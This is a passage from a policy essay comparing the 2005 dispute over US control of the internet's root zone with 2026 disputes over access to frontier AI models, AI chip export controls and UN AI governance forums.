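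Governments make a broader version of the fairness argument. A UN advisory body, whose final report Chesterman cites, found that the seven G7 countries were party to all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred states were party to none. States in the second group have little reason to expect an informal arrangement among companies, experts and interested governments to include them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes the UN climate convention as a model of equal participation, with heavier duties for some countries than others, and also draws on World Trade Organization negotiations.

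China supports the UN process. Since July 2025 it has also promoted its own proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, which Russia's president has backed. A body based there would answer the objection to American dominance, but it would not necessarily meet Bekele's demand for rules that others help to write.

The practical difficulty with a central body is that it takes a long time to negotiate. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to agree on a 38% cut. The paper adds that central bodies for new technologies are especially hard to create when a few states have much larger stakes than the rest, or when companies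 know far more than governments. Both conditions apply to AI. Central bodies also have advantages, since a single institution is cheaper for poor countries to follow than dozens of scattered meetings, which Ghana complained about in Tunis.

### The case that AI is too different

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer considers whether each technology posed serious security or safety risks, had both civilian and military uses, was expensive to develop, and depended on physical things that governments could control. Of the four, he rates only the internet as free of serious security risk, at least at the start. He concludes that AI could follow the internet's model of private, consensus-based governance only if it proved to pose minimal risks.

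If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, he thinks elements of nuclear governance fit better, perhaps including something like an IAEA. If it is dangerous but cheap, he prefers the approach biologists took in the 1970s, when they paused risky experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. He warns against copying American encryption policy, which restricted exports of strong products until the late 1990s. Determined foreigners got strong encryption anyway, American companies lost sales, and the weaker versions made for export left security holes that lasted for years.

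The condition of minimal risk was debatable in 2024 and is much harder to defend now that American agencies have described discoveries by AI companies as a significant threat to sensitive systems. Chesterman also doubts that the nuclear alternative is available. He sees no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and the Global Digital Compact that UN members adopted in 2024 did not mention an AI agency.

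But Vermeer compares AI with the whole internet, whose standards grew out of an open academic culture. The root was the exception because it had a single point of control. His findings are therefore a good reason not to govern AI as engineers govern internet standards, but they are less informative about how states behave when one of them controls something the others depend on.

Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who sat on the WGIG and later on ICANN's board, thinks much of the 2005 work still applies. In *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, published on CircleID, he argues that AI governance should involve all groups, rest on shared principles and rules, and treat technical and political questions together, as the WGIG's definition of internet governance did. But he concludes that AI needs more regulation than the internet did, because its risks are greater and, unlike the internet, AI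 systems can act on their own.

He also thinks the politics have changed. Around the time of the summit, he writes, governments increasingly believed that globalisation would benefit everyone, but now "Zero-Sum Games are back" between the big powers. In February 2026 the United States voted against the UN resolution that appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI, and later that month a White House official told a summit in New Delhi that his government totally rejected "global governance of AI".

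He is right about the mood, but the contrast is weaker for the root than for the rest of the summit. Governments could all gain from cheaper connections and better access, but either the Commerce Department alone approved changes to the root or it did not. The challengers and the Americans treated that question as zero-sum in 2005 too.

### The root, models and chips compared

The writers above mostly compare whole fields. The table instead compares what governments have fought over: approval of changes to the root zone, access to frontier models that run on a company's own computers, and advanced AI chips.

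| Property | Root zone approval, 2005 | Hosted frontier models, 2026 | Advanced AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled | Edits to one small, public file | Use of a service | Sales of goods, and some rentals |
| Who holds it | The Commerce Department, through an agreement with VeriSign | American developers, whom Commerce can restrict under export law | Nvidia and TSMC, whose exports Commerce licenses |
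| What sharing costs the holder | Almost nothing | Computing time, more risk of misuse, and part of its lead | Chips it could have used itself, and part of its lead |
| What exclusion does | One country's names fail within about two days, but its connections survive | Users lose a tool the same evening, and can switch to older or rival models | Nothing at first, but the buyer gradually falls behind |
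| How fast the advantage fades | It lasts as long as everyone uses the same root | Within months, as other developers catch up | Over years, as rivals improve their own chips |
| Military value | Slight | High, especially for cyberattacks and codebreaking | High, because such models need them |

The most important difference is that everyone could already use the root in 2005. The challengers wanted a say in changes to it, which the department had never refused. Washington would have given up little by agreeing. With AI models, other governments can ask for both access and a say over who gets it. The G7 leaders asked only for access. The closest equivalent to what Brazil wanted in Tunis would be a vote on American export licences. The United States would give up much more by granting that, because officials consider some of those licences important to national security.

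The two advantages also differ in origin. The root is valuable because everyone agrees on it, so a country that built its own would cut itself off from names that others could reach. A country that builds its own model gets a worse model for a while, but it loses nothing else and doesn't need anyone's permission. This is what Mok's remark about "one AI" means in practice. American control over models is therefore easier to escape than control over the root, though escaping it is far more expensive, since a copy of the root zone fits on a floppy disk. *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, Digital Watch's summary of a 2025 IGF session, reports that several participants worried about how few companies dominate AI.

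Vermeer's warning about encryption applies better to open-weight models, which people can copy, than to hosted ones like Fable 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the technology behind a hosted model stays centralised even though its capability is available worldwide.

The source of the power affects how a dispute could end. Amending one agreement was enough to end the American role in the root, but export control legislation would remain available to the next administration even if this one chose not to use it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority for the June order plausible but the facts behind it murky. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut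 global safety and governance. A promise to leave foreign users alone would be more reliable if Congress wrote it into law.

Frontier AI's military value further weakens the precedent. By 2014 American officials could describe control of the root as a clerical burden that gave their opponents a talking point. An agency that has just learned of flaws in widely used cryptography is unlikely to see early access to the models that found them as a burden.

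### Two questions on which the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a government keeps this kind of control after using it. We can't tell from the root dispute, because the United States never deleted a country from the root. Mueller expects exclusion to encourage self-reliance abroad, and Vermeer's account of encryption suggests the same. People who want a UN body to share control over AI need that control to last through years of negotiations. If it fades quickly once Washington uses it, governments may do better to fund alternatives than to negotiate a treaty.

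The other question is whether discussion can substitute for a transfer of power. Pielemeier and colleagues think a forum can achieve a good deal if its members make commitments and someone checks that they keep them. Bekele wants poorer countries to help write the rules, and wants a forum that can hear evidence. Mueller doubts that the IGF is still the right place for these discussions, because it has no regulatory leverage. In his history, the dispute over ICANN eased only after the United States gave up control. Both sides can cite the IGF as evidence, since UN members made it permanent in December 2025 but it still has no power to make decisions.

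## Can a state use such control without driving others away?

A stronger version of Mueller's view about exclusion and self-reliance is that a state loses control over a shared technology once it uses that control against others. If that is right, the Commerce Department could have deleted one country's domain from the root but not a second, because other countries would by then have moved to a root of their own.

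The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the best-known theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that new members of a financial or data network usually connect to the hubs that already have the most connections, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic, and many of those are within reach of American law. A government with legal authority over a hub, and institutions at home that can use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut somebody out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained records of those messages, and in 2012, under American pressure, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

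Farrell and Newman also warn that overuse gives governments and companies that fear they will be next a reason to build a way around the hub. But the theory doesn't specify how much use is too much. This makes it hard to refute, because anyone can call the use excessive if others leave and moderate if they stay. A testable prediction also has to account for what the way around costs and how much it benefits the country that builds it.

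With that added, the theory gives different answers for the root, AI models and AI chips. The root was as concentrated as a hub can be, but NTIA was a telecommunications agency with no programme for coercing foreign countries. The theory therefore predicts that Washington would rarely use this power, and that other governments would complain without leaving. AI models and chips come under BIS, whose job is to restrict exports. For these, the theory predicts that BIS would use its power over both, and that other countries would stop depending on the models much sooner than on the chips.

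### The .xxx domain

The Commerce Department never refused a change to the root zone, but in August 2005 it kept one from coming up for approval. ICM Registry, headed by the British entrepreneur Stuart Lawley, wanted to run .xxx as an address for pornographic sites, so that people could recognise them or filter them out. On 1 June 2005 ICANN's board voted 6 to 3 to negotiate a contract. The decision was already open to criticism, because an outside panel had advised ICANN that the application did not represent a clearly defined community, which the rules required.

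Commerce officials at first supported the domain. The Internet Governance Project's *Review of Documents Released under the Freedom of Information Act* (2006) covers 88 pages of government documents that ICM obtained. In June an adviser asked colleagues for material on "why this (xxx) is a good thing". NTIA staff told conservative groups that the agency had authority only over the technical side of domain names. The agency's press officers persuaded CNN and the Associated Press to remove references to the department's role from their stories. Thousands of protest e-mails arrived, most of them with identical text from the website of the Family Research Council, a Christian lobby group. A Commerce official warned that the group's founder, the broadcaster James Dobson, would determine "how ugly this really gets".

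On 11 August, five days before ICANN's board was due to vote on the .xxx contract, NTIA's head, Michael Gallagher, wrote to ICANN, citing nearly 6,000 letters and e-mails and asking for more time. The chair of ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee sent a similar letter the next day, after NTIA had e-mailed him its own. ICANN and the US government publicly used the chair's letter to explain the delay. Over the following months, NTIA staff called other governments and urged them to write to ICANN against .xxx. ICANN turned ICM down in May 2006.

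The Internet Governance Project opposed American oversight, but an independent review panel later confirmed the core of its account. According to the panel's declaration of February 2010, which ICANN (2016) filed as an exhibit in another case, protests from domestic groups appeared to have prompted a "volte face" by the US government, and some people in the department had indicated that .xxx would not enter the root without the government's approval, whatever ICANN decided. The panel found by 2 votes to 1 (ICANN, 2010) that the board had settled the question of community in ICM's favour in June 2005 and then reopened it, in breach of its commitment to neutral and fair procedures.

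Nobody has documented who ordered the American change of position. The e-mails from late July are heavily redacted, and the claim that Dobson had taken the matter to Karl Rove, President Bush's political adviser, comes from outside the released documents. ICANN approved .xxx in March 2011, and it entered the root the following month with the Commerce Department's approval. American pressure had helped delay the domain for more than five years, although the department never used its power to veto it.

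This was a use of power, but other governments did not see it simply as a use of power against them. In July, Brazil, Denmark, France and others had complained that ICANN was approving .xxx without proper advice from governments, and an American delegate had replied that they had been given several years to object. In November, Sweden's government sent ICANN a letter that supported making it independent of the United States and also asked it to postpone .xxx. Critics of American oversight gained a good argument three months before Tunis, at what the panel called a "singularly delicate juncture". But many of them also disliked the domain, so none had much reason to leave the root over it.

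### Iraq and Libya

Two other stories are more dramatic but have much weaker support. The first is that Washington switched off Iraq's domain, .iq, around the time of the 2003 invasion, but there was no working domain to switch off. IANA (2005) found that .iq "was never active". InfoCom, a Texas company, had run it for most of its existence, and its only two names appeared to point to the registry itself.

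The rumour has some basis. American courts convicted InfoCom's managers of money laundering and related crimes, one of them for dealing in the property of a designated terrorist, which left .iq with a manager that could not run it. In June 2004 the American-led occupation authority asked ICANN how to move the domain, and that December Iraq's interim prime minister, Ayad Allawi, formally requested the transfer. According to IANA (2015), .iq passed on 29 July 2005 to Iraq's communications commission, which the occupation authority had created. The United States did shape what happened to .iq, but through a criminal court and a military occupation. When the Commerce Department approved the transfer, it gave Iraq a working domain.

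Libya's .ly domain stopped working for several days in April 2004, while the United States was still easing its sanctions on the country, and some people suspected Washington. The usual explanation is that rival parties who each claimed to run the domain quarreled, and its own name servers then stopped answering. Those servers are one level below the root, so they can fail without anyone changing the root zone file. No evidence has emerged of an American order, but the suspicion gave the challengers an advantage in 2005. Because a single government approved changes to the root, and did so in private, people could plausibly blame it for any outage.

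### Ukraine's request

The closest anyone has come to the Syrian scenario was a request from Ukraine in 2022. Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space* reports that Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru and .рф and the old Soviet domain .su, help revoke the security certificates of sites that used them, and shut down the root servers in Russia. Ukraine separately asked RIPE NCC, the European address registry, to take away Russian members' right to use their internet addresses.

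ICANN refused Ukraine's request to cut Russia off from the domain space. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, warned of the "devastating and permanent effects" of unilateral action against the Russian domains (Domain Incite, *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*) and cited ICANN's policies, which do not let it disconnect a domain unilaterally (Digital Watch, *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off from the domain space*). RIPE NCC refused too. The Internet Governance Project (2022) backed sanctions against Russia's war effort but called the request "misguided and dangerous" because communication across borders depends on neutral registries.

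Marby, who had to make the decision, thought that punishing one country would do lasting damage to the system every country shared. This is close to the claim under test. His refusal is evidence that the claim influences decisions, but not that it is true, because nobody saw what would have happened if he had agreed.

The certificates come closer to a test. Under sanctions, some Western companies stopped issuing them to Russian customers, and Russia's government set up its own certificate authority within weeks. Yandex's browser accepted the new certificates, but the leading foreign browsers did not. Russian banks could keep serving customers at home who installed the right software, while foreign visitors got a security warning. Exclusion thus quickly produced a substitute, but one that mostly worked only inside Russia. Russia had also prepared for the loss of the root with a 2019 law that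 ordered a national version of the DNS. Deleting .ru would therefore have harmed Russians' contact with foreigners much more than the spread of propaganda inside Russia, which Ukraine most wanted to stop.

### Why the rival roots stayed small

A root is easy to copy, and engineers in Europe did so in 2002 without waiting for the US to remove a country from it. Their Open Root Server Network (ORSN), which Mueller and colleagues mention as a check on US authority, normally published the same list as ICANN's servers, but its operators could keep a domain that the official root had dropped. If the US had removed Syria's domain, ORSN could have kept it working for anyone whose internet provider used the network, but few providers did. The operators closed ORSN at the end of 2008, and a revival in 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, remained small.

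China's experiment attracted more attention. In early 2006 Chinese state media announced top-level domains in Chinese characters for "China", "company" and "network", and boasted that users could reach them without ICANN's servers. Many people abroad thought the root had split. In fact, software in China converted the new names into longer ones ending in .cn, which was already in the official root, so foreigners without that software could not use the short forms. China later asked ICANN for a country domain in Chinese characters, which entered the official root in 2010. China had the money, engineers and motive to run a separate root, but it still preferred an entry in the one that Washington supervised.

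United Press International's *U.S. against U.N. Internet control* (2005) quotes David Mussington, an analyst at RAND, who thought the worst outcome of a failed summit would be China or another country setting up its own root servers. He had heard people call this the "nuclear option". The name fits because a country that did this would also have damaged itself.

Suppose Brazil had set up its own root in 2005. Its engineers would have copied the root zone file onto a few servers and asked Brazilian providers to change the list of addresses their resolvers use to find the root. This would have been cheap and quick. As long as the copy matched the original, users would have noticed no difference and gained nothing. Then suppose Brazil had added a domain of its own, .amazonia. Customers in Portugal could not have reached a shop at a .amazonia address, because their resolvers would not have found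 the domain. E-mail sent to that address from abroad would have bounced. The shop would have needed a .br name as well, and its owner would soon have had little reason to keep paying for the .amazonia one.

Each network operator does best on the root that most others use, so none wants to move first. But if all of them moved on the same day, hardly any would lose, because the new root could carry every existing domain. Washington could therefore probably have deleted a small, isolated country's domain from the root without driving other countries away, since they would have gained little by leaving except protection against being deleted themselves. Deleting Brazil's or China's might have given dozens of governments the same reason to leave at the same time. Digital signatures on the root zone have since made leaving somewhat harder, because resolvers that check them would also have to be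 set to trust the new root's key.

The evidence from the root fits Farrell and Newman's theory fairly well. The United States rarely used its power over the root, and other governments protested in meetings but kept using it. The theory also helps account for a fact the simple claim misses, that Washington's most damaging use of power was over a different part of the internet. The surveillance Snowden revealed was a panopticon effect on internet traffic, yet it helped turn the technical bodies against American oversight of the root, so a government can weaken its position at one hub by what it does at another.

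### Models that others can download

Unlike an alternative internet root, an AI model near the frontier takes enormous amounts of computing power to create, but it is useful even if nobody else adopts it. A hospital in Lyon can run a model that no other hospital uses.

It also doesn't have to train one, because developers publish open-weight models that lag the best closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, had matched the closed model Fable 5 and was 177 days behind.

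Raschka's scores date the June order's effect quite precisely, since Kimi K3.1 Pro already scored higher than Fable 5 when its developer released the weights on 4 November. Within five months of Fable 5's release, anyone abroad with enough hardware could download a model that had a higher overall score and that the Commerce Secretary could not switch off. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. An index of general ability can also hide a wider gap in the field that worried officials in June.

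The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Three months earlier, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and models, so the figures do not show that the gap has widened again. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of the overall lag, which rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Open models are still behind, with no clear sign that they are about to catch up.

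A lag of half a year still gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools, which was the purpose of giving Mythos to selected organisations first. But it is a short time to extract political concessions from another country. The models that lag behind are also already dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

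American allies that want to avoid American control have an awkward alternative, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A French ministry that moved from Fable to Kimi would still depend on a foreign supplier. It would be less dependent than before, since Beijing can't withdraw weights the ministry has already downloaded, but Chinese developers could stop publishing new versions. The ministry would also need chips to run the model, and the United States has much stronger control over those.

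### Chips outside American control

Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, so chips provide the longest record of repeated use. If control lasted only while unused, it should be visibly failing by now. China has certainly tried to escape. Its leading designer of AI chips, Huawei, expects to double the number it makes this year, and Epoch AI estimates the result in units of Nvidia's H100:

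| | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their combined computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Its most powerful chip does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's four-year-old H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Huawei's immediate obstacle is memory. AI chips need stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and Chinese factories make too little of it. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times the domestic supply would raise that to only about 11%. With enough memory, Huawei would still be limited by its processors, because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Those machines come from ASML, a Dutch company, so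 this control depends on an ally's consent as well as American law.

Smuggling does matter for China as a whole. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled in through 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, though the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. Epoch AI also found that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else.

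So the strong claim is wrong about chips, at least over four years. The United States used its control repeatedly, and China is still far behind. But Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia considers itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market, and that analysts at Bernstein expect its share of Chinese sales of AI processors to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. American restrictions are only part of the cause. Beijing now steers its companies towards Chinese chips. It wants them to use Nvidia hardware only abroad, while American rules let Chinese customers use Nvidia's H200 only inside China, so a company that obeyed both governments could not use the chip anywhere.

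Washington can still slow China down by refusing to sell, but it can't get much by threatening to stop sales that have already stopped. Farrell and Newman's theory explains China's slow move away from American suppliers well, since it expects a targeted state to look for a way around the hub, whether or not the search succeeds. It is less useful for predicting when the state that controls the hub starts to lose influence. Washington began losing influence over China years before Huawei could replace what Nvidia had sold.

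### What allies did after June 2026

China was always a target of the chip controls, whereas the June order was the first sharp test of how friendly countries respond. Their response is hard to interpret because several of them had already decided to depend less on the United States. Yicai's *美国封锁Anthropic部分模型境外访问，盟友加快AI主权布局* (2026), a Chinese business report from three days after the order, describes allies speeding up plans for their own AI. Yet the main plans it lists are older than the order. Britain had announced its £1.1 billion programme on 8 June, four days before the order. The European Commission had proposed its technology package at the start of the month, including a second Chips Act, a law on cloud computing and AI, and a plan to get public offices to use more European open-source software. Japan had also been paying for independence for years, with more than a trillion yen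 for Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips at home.

These governments were hedging before anyone had cut them off, as the ORSN engineers and the Russian legislators had done with the root. The possibility of exclusion was enough to make them spend money, which suggests that control can drive others away before its holder uses it. The order mostly gave them a better argument for the spending. Carney drew a comparison with the 2008 financial crisis, when banks turned out to be dangerously exposed to one another. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight".

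The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that French and German intelligence agencies have turned to European suppliers, that Germany's armed forces rejected contracts with the American data company Palantir, and that European officials are promoting Mistral, a Paris developer, as the EU's only major home-grown competitor in frontier AI. These moves show a general distrust of American suppliers, and not all of them can be attributed to the June order. The order did not apply to Palantir, and the German objection was about who would control Germany's data.

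Britain sought closer ties with Washington, which the theory of overuse doesn't predict. Its prime minister, Keir Starmer, lobbied for continued access, and his AI adviser, Jade Leung, coordinated talks between the two governments and Anthropic, hoping to get Britain onto any future list of approved countries. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also argued that Britain needed AI capacity of its own. The two policies are compatible, since a government that can't replace a supplier this year has good reason to keep its access while it looks for another. In the short run, excluding allies may even increase a state's influence over them, because they will offer more to avoid being excluded again.

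It is too early to tell how long that influence will last. Less than six months have passed since Commerce withdrew the order, and foreign customers could have gone back to Fable 5. Better evidence would be whether they now keep a second model ready, and whether European governments still pay for Mistral's models when an American one is clearly better.

The British programme will take longer to judge. More than £750 million of it goes to a national AI supercomputer that should open to researchers and start-ups in 2030. The government has also set aside £400 million for new kinds of chips. It wants to be an early customer for British designers, spending £150 million of that money this summer on chips for running models that already exist. But Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced chips, so its designers will probably have to have them made by TSMC in Taiwan, and American export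 rules can apply to what TSMC makes.

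## Does a forum without powers settle a dispute over control?

The challengers left Tunis with an annual meeting and no share in approving changes to the root. Eleven years later the United States gave up the approval role. The meeting may have helped by giving other governments somewhere to complain until Washington was ready to give up the role, but the order of events alone doesn't show that it did. How much the meeting contributed matters now because the United Nations began a similar annual meeting about AI in 2026.

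In Tunis, the challengers received the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which gave them a place to talk, and a promise of "enhanced cooperation", which was meant to put all governments on an equal footing in internet policy but which nobody there defined. APC and other civil society groups later told a UN working group that governments had meant the forum mainly for broader questions and had reserved the narrower question of American oversight for enhanced cooperation. Judging Tunis by the forum alone therefore leaves out the part of the agreement that concerned the root.

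### Twenty years of meetings

The IGF first met in Athens in 2006. Its organisers chose openness, security, diversity and access as the main themes and left out critical internet resources, the category that includes the root. After several governments complained, the subject got a main session in Rio de Janeiro the following year. Officials could then criticise the Commerce Department's role in front of the people who ran the system, but they could not change it there. Participants don't vote, and although the Tunis text allows the forum to make recommendations "where appropriate", it has never negotiated any.

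The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has lasted partly because it makes no decisions. Governments that feared a UN council could support it without risk, and most of those that wanted a council had no reason to close the one UN meeting where they could raise the matter. UN members renewed it in 2010 and 2015. By 2025 it had inspired more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, according to Afnic, the registry for France's .fr domain. Afnic, which has long campaigned for the IGF, values it as a place where people reach informal understandings. That benefit is real but hard to measure.

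### Two attempts to define a phrase

Under the Tunis text, the UN Secretary-General was to start the process towards enhanced cooperation by the end of March 2006. Seven years later, governments still disagreed about whether it had started. *The Enhanced Cooperation Process* (2013), a press briefing by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), describes one camp that thought the process was still in its preliminary stages and another that thought organisations were already cooperating in this way. They also disagreed about whether the process was for everyone or mainly for governments.

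In December 2012 the UN General Assembly asked for a working group to sort this out. It had 42 members, 22 of them from governments, and it began by sending out a questionnaire. The answers, which UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, published, show how little the respondents had in common:

- Russia's telecoms ministry thought the purpose was to let governments work together on internet policy on an equal footing, with an equal role and responsibility for each.
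- Sweden's foreign ministry thought the purpose was to help everyone take part more effectively, and that the existing arrangements remained the most suitable.
- ICANN thought it was already doing it, through its Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). It added that the committee's advice could not become a veto.
- The Walt Disney Company took the phrase as recognition that people make more progress by working together.

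Russia's domain registry, answering separately from the ministry, agreed with an Internet Society analysis that the Tunis language was "full of creative ambiguity". The Internet Governance Project, Mueller's group, thought the phrase was meant to placate governments that wanted a stronger role, without committing the United States to anything, and to be "vague enough" that both sides could "pretend that they had resolved" the underlying problem. It called debating the finer points a waste of time and suggested that the United States step back from its special role instead.

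That suggestion soon came closer to happening than anything the working group discussed. NTIA offered to give up the role in March 2014, and a few weeks later the group held its last meeting without agreeing on recommendations. The General Assembly ordered a second group in 2015. It first met on 30 September 2016, hours before the IANA contract expired, and finished in January 2018, also without agreement.

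The second failure is more informative than the first. If enhanced cooperation had meant only ending American control, the group could have declared it achieved in October 2016. Its members kept disagreeing because some governments also wanted states to have more authority than companies and engineers in making internet policy, which the American withdrawal did not give them. Later in 2018, at the ITU's four-yearly conference in Dubai, the Arab Group proposed giving the ITU a role in the GAC, according to a summary published by ICANN.

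### The 2025 review

The UN reviewed the results of the summit again in December 2025, twenty years after Tunis. Diplomats circulated the third revision of the text under a "silence procedure", in which a draft passes if no government objects by a deadline. Some governments objected to several dozen paragraphs. They then objected to a fourth, compromise version, and the president of the General Assembly had to step in. Members adopted the final text by consensus on 17 December.

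UN member states made the IGF a permanent UN forum, asked the Secretary-General to propose a way to fund it, and scheduled the next review for 2035. They disagreed about whether governments should have a separate meeting inside the forum. According to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, some states wanted one as an answer to the call for enhanced cooperation, while others feared it would change the nature of the forum. They compromised on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders".

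As in Tunis, people with different views could find support in the wording. Afnic welcomed the outcome as deepening the multistakeholder approach, whereas RCC, the communications body of a group of former Soviet states, told its readers that it favoured "consolidating a multilateral approach".

In 2026 a UN expert group made 68 recommendations for the forum's future. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review that Wolfgang Kleinwächter wrote for Germany's domain registry, describes the main ones. Four new policy networks, including one on AI, would produce more practical results. The forum would still not negotiate, and governments would hold their dialogue within existing sessions instead of the separate track that Kleinwächter says several of them had sought without success since 2005.

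The forum's next meeting is in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. Kenya proposed the theme "Governing the Future of Intelligence", and some members of the 40-person planning group objected that "governing" sounded too much like "government". Australia had made a similar objection to "governance" in Tunis.

### Doha

Governments that want more than a forum have usually turned to the ITU, where only states vote. Its top conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, with 179 of its 194 members present. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, lists agreements on AI to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards, and help developing countries build skills. These add to the ITU's work on technical standards and training. Gibson lists no agreement on access to frontier models or chips.

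Before the conference, governments did submit proposals on ICANN's area of work, including DNS security and internet identifiers, and on the review of the telecommunications treaty that had split them in 2012. A group of African countries filed an amendment on the treaty review two days before the opening. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* found that the ITU's closing announcement does not give the outcome of the proposals, and the agency has restricted the provisional text of the agreements to authorised users. A transfer of ICANN's work to the ITU would almost certainly have been announced, but smaller changes in the ITU's remit are possible.

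Fiona Alexander managed the handover of the root for the US government. A week before the conference ended, she wrote in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) that open battles over the internet appeared to be fading, and that the 2016 transfer had "defanged" the charge that the United States controlled it. She has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the proposals in Doha fit it fairly well, since they were about the ITU's remit and no longer about a single government's power.

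### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

UN members agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to create two bodies for AI, neither of which can make rules. The General Assembly set out their mandates in August 2025 without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and reports every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss the report and cooperation, and share good practice.

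The consensus broke in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained because one of the members directs an AI institute at Sberbank, a Russian bank. America's closest allies voted in favour, so the United States was more isolated than it had been in Tunis, where Australia and Canada often took its side. It lost nothing by being isolated, because the panel has no authority over American companies.

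Michael Kratsios, the White House official who rejected "global governance of AI" in New Delhi that month, also dismissed the planned Dialogue as bureaucracy. According to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. He defined digital sovereignty as countries' right to choose AI products without others forcing them to take sides, an apparent reference to the United States.

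The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, a week after the Commerce Department withdrew its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The panel presented its first report, written in three months. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called for an inclusive and beneficial system of AI governance and for a move from abstract ethics to implementation. It mentions no commitment by any government or company, although Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with every reason to present the meeting as a success. The second Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. That autumn, the General Assembly will review the compact and decide what happens to the Dialogue and the panel.

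### China's own organisation

Nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, China turned its 2025 proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization into a treaty. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia, signed it in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. By mid-August the treaty had 38 signatories. In November China became the first to ratify it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), so the organisation is not yet fully operating.

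ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported in August that US officials took the alliance seriously enough to be drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. In 2005, by contrast, the challengers had no organisation of their own to join, so Brazil and Iran could only ask for a share in an American arrangement.

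The Shanghai body is intergovernmental, as the WGIG's councils would have been, but China says the body will focus on practical partnerships and on building skills in poorer countries. That could be useful to Laos or Pakistan, but it would not give them a say in what Chinese developers release and to whom. It also does nothing about American chip controls. Indonesia signed in July, and in November the Commerce Department listed it among five countries whose chip purchases need a licence.

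### The two forums compared

| | Internet Governance Forum | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Discuss internet policy, including the root; it may make recommendations but has no oversight function | Discuss cooperation on AI and the panel's annual report |
| The state that holds control | The United States opposed a UN forum, then accepted one and sent officials to it | The United States voted against the panel's members and dismissed the Dialogue |
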